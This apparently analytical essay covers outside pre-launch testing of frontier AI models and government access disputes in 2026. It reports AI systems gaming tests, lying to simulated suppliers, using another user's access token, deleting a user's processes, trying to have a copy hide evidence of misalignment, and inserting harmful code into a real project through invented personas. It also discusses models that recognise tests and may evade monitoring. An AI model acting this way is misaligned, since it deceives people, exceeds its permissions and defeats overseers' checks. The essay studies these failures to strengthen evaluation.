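In those three days, UK AISI found no research sabotage by an early snapshot of Opus 4.6. It later confirmed that its conclusions seemed to hold for the final model. The snapshot refused safety research tasks in 26% of interactions, far less often than the 4.5 models.

The results on evaluation awareness were less reassuring:

| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
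|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned being evaluated | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Picked out the test from two conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Recognised a single test conversation as a test | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

So Opus 4.6 mentioned evaluation less often but was better at recognising it when asked. The figures for single conversations could partly reflect a greater readiness to call anything a test, since UK AISI's summary doesn't give the share of real conversations that the model mislabelled as tests. The paired comparison avoids that problem, because the model had to choose one of the two and would have scored 50% by guessing.

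UK AISI wrote that the model might sabotage research extremely rarely, or wait until it was confident that nobody would catch it, and that the testers had tried only a limited number of scenarios of one type. It did not attribute these limitations to the three days. Another two weeks would have allowed more scenarios and helped somewhat in detecting rare sabotage, but would have done little to expose a model that waits.

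US CAISI used its week to run hundreds of hacking challenges and to see how well Opus 4.6 could assist cybersecurity experts. The work found previously unknown vulnerabilities in both open and closed source software, which CAISI planned to report to the software's maintainers. It used tens of millions of tokens, which is modest for a test of agents, since METR had allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million for a single attempt at one task. CAISI also spent a week red teaming the model on biology. Anthropic describes the questions CAISI asked but not the answers.

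Andon Labs came across worrying behaviour in Opus 4.6 while testing how well it could run a simulated vending-machine business. The model achieved the best result so far, partly by fixing prices with competitors, lying to suppliers and failing to pay a refund it had promised. Its instructions encouraged this by saying that only its final bank balance mattered, but the result still shows that tests with different set-ups can give quite different impressions of the same model.

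### Apollo declines

Apollo received an early checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on Saturday 24 January 2026 and another on Monday 26 January. Anthropic launched the model on 5 February, 12 days after the first checkpoint. According to miclchen, Apollo has indicated that it had less than 12 days to test.

In a summary it co-wrote for the system card, Apollo reported that preliminary tests had found no egregious misalignment but that the model often remarked on being evaluated. Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which it expected to take significant time. It therefore gave no formal assessment and asked that nobody treat its work as evidence of alignment or misalignment.

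This appears to conflict with UK AISI's finding that Opus 4.6 mentioned evaluation in only 2.3% of interactions. The most likely explanation is that the two organisations used different scenarios. A simulated day's work at an AI company may look more natural to a model than a situation built to tempt it into deception. The organisations may also have read different parts of the output or counted remarks differently. Apollo published no figure for Opus 4.6, so its result can't be compared directly with UK AISI's, or with the 58% it had found for Sonnet 4.5.

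Without that figure, it is also hard to say why Apollo reported findings on Sonnet 4.5 but declined to report any on Opus 4.6. Perhaps the newer model was much more suspicious, or Apollo had become less willing to publish results with such a large caveat. A shorter lead time doesn't explain the difference, because the 12 days for Opus 4.6 is longer than any lead time published for Sonnet 4.5.

### What the further experiments might involve

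Apollo Research did not list the experiments it had in mind. Its paper *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), published four months later, gives a fair idea of them by setting out what Apollo thinks testers need in general.

Evaluators first read the model's raw chain of thought and count how often it contains a suspicion of being tested. They then find out whether that suspicion changes the model's behavior. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo did this by editing o3's reasoning. Removing remarks about evaluation raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such remarks lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. This is much better evidence than a correlation, because the experimenters changed the suspicion themselves. But it requires permission to rewrite a model's reasoning and let the model continue from there, which ordinary black-box access doesn't provide.

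Editing the text can't reveal suspicions that the model never writes down, so Apollo Research wants access to the model's activations. When Anthropic examined the activations of Mythos Preview, a later model, it found unspoken awareness that it was being tested at a rate of 6.5%, and spoken awareness at 0.8%. Apollo also wants developers to provide steering, which means suppressing the internal signals associated with being tested to see whether the model then behaves worse.

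A tester needs about 190 runs with the edit and 190 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a change as large as o3's rise from 13.2% to 24.2%, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a change from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 of each. With a decent rate limit, a program could finish even the larger experiment in a few days.

Designing the experiments is probably slower. Testers have to work out which details revealed that a scenario was a test, rewrite it, and check that the model no longer flags it and that the new version still tests the same thing. Removing one clue may expose another. If they can steer the model, they also have to find a steering strength that changes its beliefs without garbling its output, and compare the results with steering in irrelevant directions to show that the effect is real. Apollo couldn't prepare much of this in advance because it depended on what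 made this model suspicious.

More time might not have been enough either. Anthropic had full access to Opus 4.6 and used steering to suppress one signal of test awareness. The model then did moderately worse in automated audits, mostly because it cooperated more with harmful requests. In tests of blackmail, framing people for crimes and research sabotage, misbehaviour stayed near zero. But the model's activations in the blackmail test showed that unspoken awareness of being tested was still fairly common after steering. Anthropic also pointed out that noticing a possible test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case suppressing the signal would make the model look worse than it is in practice.

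### What to make of a missing assessment

Apollo's preliminary result barely changes the odds that the model is safe. A safe model would very probably have passed the tests, but so would an unsafe one that recognised them and behaved well because of that. The result shouldn't count as a mild fail either, since a well-behaved model may also notice that a scenario looks artificial.

A specialist organisation's tests produced findings on a Claude model in September, but in January the organisation judged that it would learn little from similar work in the time available. Declining the assessment was more useful than publishing a low deception rate with a caveat, because people would have repeated the rate without the caveat.

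The launch doesn't seem to have depended on Apollo. Anthropic's teams test a model for dangerous capabilities and write a report, another internal team criticises it, and the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive decide which safeguards the model needs. Outside assessments feed into this, but Anthropic doesn't describe any rule requiring a particular tester to finish. US CAISI and UK AISI are in its closing list of outside assessments, but Apollo is not. Anthropic wrote that it was still interested in outside testing with Apollo and others.

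Five days after the launch, Anthropic published a separate report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. METR's *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026) quotes two of the report's main claims. The first is that Anthropic's alignment assessment, including external testing, found no evidence of dangerous and coherent misaligned goals. The second is that Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from an assessment like that one. The first claim gives little reassurance unless the second is true. Apollo's further experiments would have independently tested the second, so their absence matters more for the sabotage report than it did for the launch decision.

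*When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, complains that Anthropic treated Apollo's missing result as a procedural footnote. That is a bit unfair, since the system card gives it its own section and prints Apollo's explanation, but the missing result had no visible consequences. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi thought that Anthropic was right to release the model but that its process "is breaking down" and might not give the right answer for the next generation. That seems reasonable. Opus 4.6 may well have been safe enough to release, but the same process would have let Anthropic launch a more dangerous model without Apollo's assessment.

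### What Anthropic tested for longer

Anthropic's own testing of Opus 4.6 was far more extensive. It tested several snapshots during training, including helpful-only versions. It ran about 2,400 investigations of the model in an automated audit, and in two more audits software agents followed up their own leads over about fifty rounds. In one biology study, 20 biologists with doctorates had up to 20 hours over three days to design new laboratory workflows, some with the model's help and some with only the internet.

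Pilot use would probably be the hardest part for outsiders to reproduce. Staff used several snapshots for ordinary work through the later stages of training and sent in hundreds of observations. Software also monitored about 10% of the model's actions in Anthropic's programming tool. In one case, the model lacked permission to submit some code, found an access token that it had identified as another user's, and used it without asking. In another, it shut down all of a user's processes because one of them appeared to be broken. A small group of outside customers also tried earlier versions.

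Anthropic says it was "under time pressure" when it used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software for evaluating that same model, and acknowledges that a misaligned model could exploit this. It also left out 3 of the 40 challenges in a public hacking benchmark, partly because of timing.

In their passages on outside testing, neither the Sonnet 4.5 system card nor the one for Opus 4.6 explains why outsiders had so little time. The first mentions the short notice, and the second gives the dates and durations. Perhaps Anthropic set its launch dates first and shared a snapshot only once it resembled the finished model.

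That reason is weak because outsiders can start before the model is finished, as UK AISI and Apollo both did with early snapshots of Opus 4.6. Because expert red teaming and trials with volunteers took longer than its other biology tests, Anthropic ran them on an earlier helpful-only snapshot, then used automated tests to check that this snapshot was about as capable as the released model. It could likewise have started Apollo earlier, on a snapshot its staff were already using, and left a final check for the last week. Sharing less finished models with more people has security risks, and a suspicion that appears late in training would still come as a surprise. But Apollo could have started rewriting its scenarios more than 12 days before the launch.

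## Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol: what better access could not settle

Apollo learned little from testing Opus 4.6 because the model kept recognising the tests. METR had different problems in 2026. Its tasks were too easy for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's next big advance. OpenAI gave METR unusually good access to GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model cheated so often that METR's estimates of its ability still differed more than twentyfold.

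### Mythos Preview and the five longest tasks

Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review meant to check that the model wouldn't damage the company's own systems. Six weeks later, on 7 April, Anthropic published a system card. It offered the model only to selected partners, for defensive cybersecurity, because Mythos Preview could autonomously find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers.

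METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview during a limited window in March, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, which doesn't give the number of days. So Anthropic's staff were already using the model when METR measured it, an order METR had objected to with GPT-5. In May, METR published a time horizon of "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

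A more precise figure would have helped Anthropic judge whether Claude Mythos Preview could speed up AI research enough to compress two years of progress into one. Anthropic concluded that it could not, but was less confident in this conclusion than for any earlier model.

The estimate was so imprecise because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. METR (2026) revised its test suite in January, increasing the total from 170 tasks to 228 and the number that were eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. But only five of the 228 were 16 hours or longer, and The Decoder quotes METR's warning that measurements in this range are "unstable".

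To get a time horizon, METR fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

P = 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here t is the time a skilled human needs for the task, h is the time horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls off. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success. Fitting the curve requires successes on tasks shorter than h and failures on longer ones. Lee (2026) makes this point about Opus 4.6 in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. The model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so the tasks provided little evidence of its upper limit.

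If a model passes nearly every task under eight hours, those tasks mostly show that its horizon is longer than eight hours. The estimate of how much longer depends on a handful of results from longer tasks. Suppose k is 1, so that the horizon h equals the task length t multiplied by the odds of success. A model that passes half of its 16-hour tasks then has a horizon of 16 hours. If it passes 66% of them, the horizon is 31 hours, and at 34% it is about 8 hours. With five tasks, one more success or failure changes the pass rate by 20 percentage points.

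### Why more days would not have fixed it

METR could have used extra days to run the five tasks again, but repeated runs of one task tend to go the same way. Suppose the correlation between them is 0.5, as in the earlier example about repeated prompts. The same correction then gives these figures for a model that really succeeds half the time:

| Runs of each task | Total runs | Worth this many independent runs | Standard error |
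|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 22 points |
| 6 | 30 | 8.6 | 17 points |
| 100 | 500 | 9.9 | 16 points |

However many runs METR adds, they give no more information than 10 independent runs would, a limit equal to the number of tasks divided by the correlation. At that limit, the 95% range for the success rate is about 19% to 81%. With k at 1, this corresponds to a horizon of 4 to 68 hours. The real calculation also uses the shorter tasks, which narrow the range somewhat, but five tasks are still a very small sample of the work that might take a person two days.

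METR has since been able to test models without a launch deadline. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR update from November, used public models and still reported that capabilities relevant to AI R&D "are getting harder to measure".

New long tasks would help, and METR was working on them. They are expensive because somebody has to write them and skilled people have to attempt them to establish how long they take. Having two people attempt each of fifty new 24-hour tasks would take 2,400 hours, or 60 working weeks. All of this can happen before access begins, but the testing window may then matter more than before, because long tasks take more of the model's time and use more of the tester's token allowance.

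Lee points out that METR's tasks, like most benchmarks, are well-defined, self-contained and easy to check. At work, people often have to decide what needs doing, deal with colleagues and change their goals halfway through, and longer tasks of the same kind would not test these abilities. A model with a 55-hour horizon on well-defined programming tasks might still be a poor substitute for a researcher over 55 hours of work.

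METR thought its suite could distinguish a much more capable model from the best publicly known ones, so a very large jump in Mythos Preview would probably have shown up. A smaller improvement is harder to judge. The interval for Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours, and David Rein of METR wrote of that result, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." That range contains the whole interval for Mythos Preview, so the exact gap between the two estimates tells us little. The overlap doesn't show that the models are equally good, because both estimates share the error that comes from METR's choice of tasks, and a direct comparison on the same tasks can be more precise than either estimate.

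The result also suggests that METR's November 2025 forecast had a thin margin of safety. Its deliberately high projection was that OpenAI's models would reach 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview reached an estimated 16 hours or more in March. This doesn't refute the forecast, which was about another company and used an older version of the task suite. Also, 13 hours is well inside the interval for Mythos Preview.

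### GPT-5.6 Sol: good access and three answers

For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had the fuller access described earlier, including the final checkpoint, the "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought. OpenAI also told METR about internal incidents involving the model. METR's post of 26 June 2026 gives no access dates, so it is unclear whether METR had more time than before.

This package filled gaps that had weakened METR's work on GPT-4.5 and o3. But METR found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its ReAct scaffold, in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one case, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

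METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure, but it could also leave the attempt out or count it as a success. To see why the choice makes such a difference, suppose a model tries ten 16-hour tasks, solves three honestly, fails one and cheats on six. The middle columns below give this model's success rate and, with k at 1, its time horizon. The last two columns give METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol.

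| Cheating counts as | Example: success rate | Example: horizon | GPT-5.6 Sol: horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 3 of 10 | 7 hours | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| No data | 3 of 4 | 48 hours | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | 9 of 10 | 144 hours | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. It is so high because excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. When cheating counts as success, few failures remain to bring the curve down, so it crosses 50% far beyond the task lengths that METR thinks its suite can measure reliably. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement.

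Each way of scoring the cheating attempts assumes something about what the model would have done if it couldn't cheat. Counting them as failures is about right if the model cheats only when it is stuck. If it takes any shortcut it notices, it could have solved some of those tasks honestly, and the resulting estimate of 11.3 hours is too low. Leaving the attempts out assumes that the model cheats as often on tasks it could solve as on tasks it couldn't. Counting them as successes is hardest to defend as a measure of research skill, though finding a hole in a test is a real and worrying ability. Any cheating that METR missed would make all three figures too high.

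The decision about how to score cheating had moved GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon by only about an hour. This time it changed the estimate by a factor of at least 24. Seeing the raw chain of thought may have helped METR spot the cheating, but METR can't use it to determine how the cheating should be scored.

Extra days would probably have been more useful here than with Mythos Preview. METR thought that the prompts in its scaffold and the wording of the tasks could also influence how often a model cheats. With more time, a tester could close the holes, make the rules more explicit and run the affected tasks again. This would presumably stop some of the cheating, but a model that is good at finding holes may find others, and the repaired suite would still have only a few very long tasks. The problem is also not limited to OpenAI's model. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* quotes METR's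 finding that Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at one programming task once METR had made it hard enough.

### What METR's conclusion rested on

METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. METR relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which together suggested that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones at software and research.

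That conclusion was probably right, but the evidence for it was less independent than a reader might expect from an outside evaluation. OpenAI supplied the scores, and the argument from the trend assumed that this model followed it. METR's own test added little, because only the lowest of the three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol is under the 20 hours that METR had found reassuring for OpenAI's models in November 2025, and the interval for that figure extends to 40 hours.

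METR concentrated on what the model could do because it thought limited capability was still the main thing preventing a catastrophic loss of control. It also drew one reassuring conclusion about alignment from the bad behaviour that it and OpenAI had seen, which included cheating and concealing misbehaviour. If OpenAI could catch these things, METR reasoned, it would probably also catch something worse, such as a model that systematically sought power. METR credited OpenAI for not training against the chain of thought, since such training might teach a model to hide its intentions, and for monitoring its internal use of the model and sharing the incidents it found.

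METR added that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Catching a lot of clumsy misbehaviour shows that a company's monitoring works on clumsy misbehaviour, but it is much less certain that the monitoring would catch a careful model. Some of the incidents weren't so clumsy, since the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR had also seen the model reason a good deal about the test environment.

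METR thought a tester would need deep access to the company's internal systems to find out whether models are behaving better or just hiding bad behavior better. It said this was impossible to check in a traditional pre-launch evaluation. That seems right, because the evidence would have to come from how the developer trains its models and monitors them at work, and API access to a finished model provides neither.

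### Who controlled the report

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, with a review by OpenAI before publication. It had described the same terms for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max seven months earlier. METR again says that the review changed none of its conclusions, and adds that it can freely publish anything that depends only on information that is now public.

OpenAI's right to block conclusions based on non-public information mattered more now that METR relied so heavily on what OpenAI told it. OpenAI might have been able to stop METR from publishing the reasoning behind its conclusion, though METR could still have published a time horizon, which settled very little. There is no sign that OpenAI tried to do this. METR thought developers had good reason to check for trade secrets and called the evaluation an excellent step forward, but it repeated its warning against treating such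 work as formal oversight.

### Opus 5.5: ten business days and different tasks

METR tested both Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, but its list of evaluation reports has no entry for either. Anthropic (2026) describes METR's results for Mythos 5 as consistent with its own view that the model remained well below its human engineers. METR's next report on a Claude model was on Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released on 22 September 2026.

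METR (2026) had 10 business days of API access for its capability tests. That is about as long as the two weeks it counted for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and half the time the European code specifies for most cases. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as the company's first release since it called for "pacing the frontier", but METR's access period was no longer than in several earlier cases.

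The tests had changed more than the window had. METR used five tasks, focusing mainly on long, difficult work relevant to AI research. One was a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments. A contest like the speedrun has an advantage over a pass-or-fail task because a better model can keep improving its score. Still, five tasks are a narrow basis for a general conclusion, and METR called the evaluation preliminary.

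It addressed whether Opus 5.5 would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. It did not assess the model's alignment or check whether Anthropic had complied with any particular policy threshold.

Anthropic's publication terms differed slightly from OpenAI's. METR worked under an unpaid agreement and drafted a summary that Anthropic could review and edit, so some of the published wording may be Anthropic's. METR approved the final text for Anthropic's system card.

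Anthropic reported that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling in the pace of development attributable to AI, and that external testing was consistent with this. An outsider can't confirm such a claim by testing the model through an API, because the claim concerns the work of the whole company. METR was also studying that question at Anthropic with much deeper access. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that METR later put the overall speed-up at around twofold.

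## Government testers and the order of access

METR could test GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5.5 because OpenAI and Anthropic chose to let it. UK AISI depends on companies' consent too, because it has no legal power to make them share a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). In 2026 its access also came to depend on the White House, which reportedly wanted American agencies to test new models before British ones did.

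### Promises and joint tests

In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to give Britain "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety. OODA Loop's *UK to get 'early or priority access' to AI models* (2023) quotes the passage. The passage doesn't specify a number of days or an unreleased version, so a company could arguably give "priority access" to a model that was already on sale.

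This vagueness made it hard to settle whether the companies had kept their word. Zach Stein-Perlman's survey of May 2024 found one recent case of a developer sharing a model early with UK AISI, and he thought even that was minimal. Anyone who took the promise to mean a test before every launch could call it broken, but a company could reply that it had never promised that. The British government hasn't made checking easier. When a member of Parliament asked in January 2026 which developers had given UK AISI access before release, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on models being tested, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

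Cooperation improved during 2024. In April, AISI announced an agreement with its American counterpart to test models jointly and share research findings and model access. The American institute signed its own access agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that August. In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 before launch. The tests covered biology, hacking and software development, and the institutes published the results two to four weeks after each model came out.

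### What UK AISI says it needs

Around the same time, the AI Security Institute listed what it needs for a high-quality evaluation: the version the company plans to release, a helpful-only version, and the ability to switch the safeguards on and off and to fine-tune the model. It asks for these because it wants to find out both how dangerous the underlying model could be and whether the safeguards are good enough to contain it, and a test of the finished product can't separate these questions. Fine-tuning matters because a well-resourced attacker might do it. The institute admits that its own methods are still far from showing everything such an attacker could get out of a model.

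The institute also asks to talk regularly with the company's own testers, before and during the work. They can explain which prompts and tools bring out the model's abilities, which safeguards the company intends to add, and what its internal tests found. The institute uses those internal results to calibrate its own tests. For example, if the institute's score is far below the company's on similar tasks, something is probably wrong with the institute's set-up.

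The institute also asks for a guarantee that the company won't log its tests. A company that kept the questions could train a later model on them, deliberately or by accident, which would make that model's scores mean little. But the company needs to know enough about the tests to trust the results and fix the problems they uncover. The institute acknowledged that the two sides still had to work out how much to share.

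Finally, the government tester needs enough time to run the tests, check the results and report back before launch. It can't easily fix the amount in advance, because it learns which tiers of testing a model needs only after testing has begun. It starts with light automated tests, and a worrying or surprising result triggers the standard tier. A worrying result in the standard tier, or a large jump in ability, triggers the most thorough one. The models that most need testing therefore take the longest, and one that goes through all three tiers could need a month or more.

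A company has reason to hesitate over this list, since a helpful-only model that the tester can also fine-tune is about the most dangerous thing it could give an outsider. To reduce that risk, the institute shares information with each group of staff only as needed, keeps lists of who has access, uses code names for the companies and the tests, and regularly has its systems tested for weaknesses.

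It has received at least part of what it asked for. Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had received systems at several stages of development, non-public configurations and internal security information, according to Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026). The researchers tried to get around early safeguards, and Anthropic changed its defences in response to their findings.

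### The American order and its 30 days

UK AISI had unusually strong access and funding in April 2026. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing, and that it released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. The article puts UK AISI's government funding at £360 million, compared with about $10 million for US CAISI that year. The British figure may cover several years, but the gap is still large.

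American policy changed on 2 June, when President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave officials 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking, with the director of the National Security Agency deciding which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". In the same period, officials had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to those models "for a period of up to 30 days" before releasing them to "other trusted partners".

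The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public launch. They are a maximum, so the government may finish in three, and the order doesn't guarantee any time to whoever tests next. The government would help choose the trusted partners, and the stated purpose is to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. The order doesn't specify whether an allied government's testing institute could be one of them. The order covers only models with advanced hacking ability, so a model dangerous mainly in biology would fall outside it.

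The order does not name CAISI. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, within the Commerce Department, which has only a consulting role under the order. The Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency lead the work. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that the May draft had left the Commerce Secretary out of the consultation. That draft also allowed up to 90 days of access, which some industry officials had wanted to cut to 14.

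The order explicitly rules out requiring a licence or government clearance. The law firm Skadden, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), still advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days.

On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order was an export control, which does not require a company's consent. RUSI explains in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that Anthropic suspended access for all its customers because it couldn't easily separate them by nationality. On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before release, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial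 Intelligence* (2026).

The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, less than three weeks after imposing them, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). ITPro reported that Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered the US government expanded early access to end the dispute. If so, a supposedly voluntary arrangement had become one of the conditions for selling a model, and developers would have good reason to take later informal requests from Washington seriously.

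Kim Myuhng-joo, the head of South Korea's AI Safety Institute, said the US restrictions on Mythos had unsettled national safety institutes (Yoo, *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*, 2026). Delegates at a meeting in Seoul wanted the US government to share relevant information earlier, before doing anything similar again.

### Mythos 5.1 goes only to Americans

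Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 to selected American organisations. It uses the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.1, which is generally available, but lets vetted researchers do cybersecurity and biology work that Fable 5.1 blocks. UK AISI did not get to test it before release.

The Financial Times, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that Anthropic had declined to provide the model and that the decision had caused concern among British officials. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The letter, which The Tribune quotes in *Build machines that serve us*, adds that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model. The report of officials'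 concern, however, rests on anonymous sources. The Financial Times also reported that this was the first major model that a developer had kept from UK AISI before launch. TNW had not independently verified the newspaper's report when it published *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

Anthropic gave no reason for leaving out UK AISI. Ticong points out that Anthropic had also limited Mythos 5 to selected American organisations after a US government review, yet UK AISI could still test it. A restricted release therefore doesn't explain the change by itself.

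One possible explanation is what happened in those tests. UK AISI gave the models internet access and turned off the developers' cyber safeguards. It recorded 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In one run, an agent tried to insert harmful code into a real open-source project and invented people to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer rejected the code, and investigators found no real harm. Anthropic then paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened its controls. That might have delayed access to Mythos 5.1 for every outside tester, but according to the Financial Times, Anthropic gave the model to comparable American organisations.

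Nationality looks like the more important factor. Anthropic said in its announcement of Mythos 5.1 that it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners as soon as possible, according to the Greek article *ΗΠΑ* ("USA") on enikos.gr. This shows that the government had some part in deciding who could use the model by 1 September, but not that anyone there had told Anthropic to exclude UK AISI in particular.

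UK AISI still had some access. Britain's Cabinet Office said the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, in the same week that Mythos 5.1 came out. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, received the older Mythos 5 only in September, after a three-month delay. The Tweakers article *Europese cyberwaakhond kan Mythos 5 na maanden vertraging testen* attributes the delay to limits set by both Anthropic and the US government.

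### The reported request and its reversal

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, both unnamed, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Agreement among three anonymous people, including officials from both governments, makes the report fairly credible, but neither the White House nor the companies confirmed it publicly.

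The American official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". UK AISI's early test of GPT-6 Astra is compatible with that policy if American agencies had tested the model first. It is less clear which launches the request affected. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) connected the request with Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all released on 22 September, but neither company had answered his questions by publication.

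The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had changed its mind. According to Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026), the newspaper attributed the change to private lobbying by Narayan and said that UK AISI could again see unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) notes that spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions.

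The next day Narayan publicly confirmed the outcome, announcing that UK AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name the others. The Indian Express notes in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that ministers had never confirmed any wider loss of access. In his speech, Narayan described weeks of work with the US government to "retain" access.

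Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. That is exactly the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, so the figure probably reflects when the public heard about the two decisions rather than when officials made them. Forty days passed between the launch of Mythos 5.1 and the Telegraph's report.

It is also unclear how long the new arrangement will last. Narayan told Bloomberg that a country relying on other people's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think UK AISI can no longer take early access for granted, and suggest that it do more in other areas, such as setting requirements for British testing firms. They note that only legislation could give it the power to demand models. Even if Parliament made testing a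 condition of selling a model in Britain, an American export control could still forbid the company to hand it over.

UK AISI has continued to publish results on recent American models. On 1 December it reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, with their safeguards disabled, had broken into Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* doesn't specify whether the institute had access to GPT-6.2 Astra before launch.

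### How a queue eats the window

The policy that the unnamed official described would delay British testers but not exclude them. If a company postponed its launch by as long as the American review took, the British would lose no testing time. If the launch date is fixed, they would lose a day of testing for every day of the review.

Suppose a model is ready for outside testing 20 business days before a fixed launch date, and the British team follows the example time budget given earlier.

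| Head start for American testers | Left for British testers | Left for studying the model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 days | 13 days |
| 10 days | 10 days | 5 days |
| 15 days | 5 days | 1.5 days |
| 20 days | None | None |

If American testers get a ten-day head start, UK AISI loses half of the 20-business-day window but more than 60% of its study time, because it still has to set up and report. The full period in the executive order is 30 calendar days, or about 21 business days, so an American review that used all of it would leave UK AISI no time before this launch. A window of 20 business days is also generous, since UK AISI had three working days with Opus 4.6, and a one-week head start would have used up all of them.

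Long agent tests make the problem worse. In the Zero Energy test, GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). A tester can start many runs in parallel but can't learn from them until they end. UK AISI found that a misconfigured router had let the model pretend to be inside the network, giving it a better starting position than the designers intended. A team with three days could discover such a mistake but would struggle to fix it and rerun the test.

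A fixed launch date also interferes with UK AISI's tiers. If the light tests turn up something alarming three days before launch, the institute has no time to run the standard ones. It can only give the company an early warning and hope for a delay.

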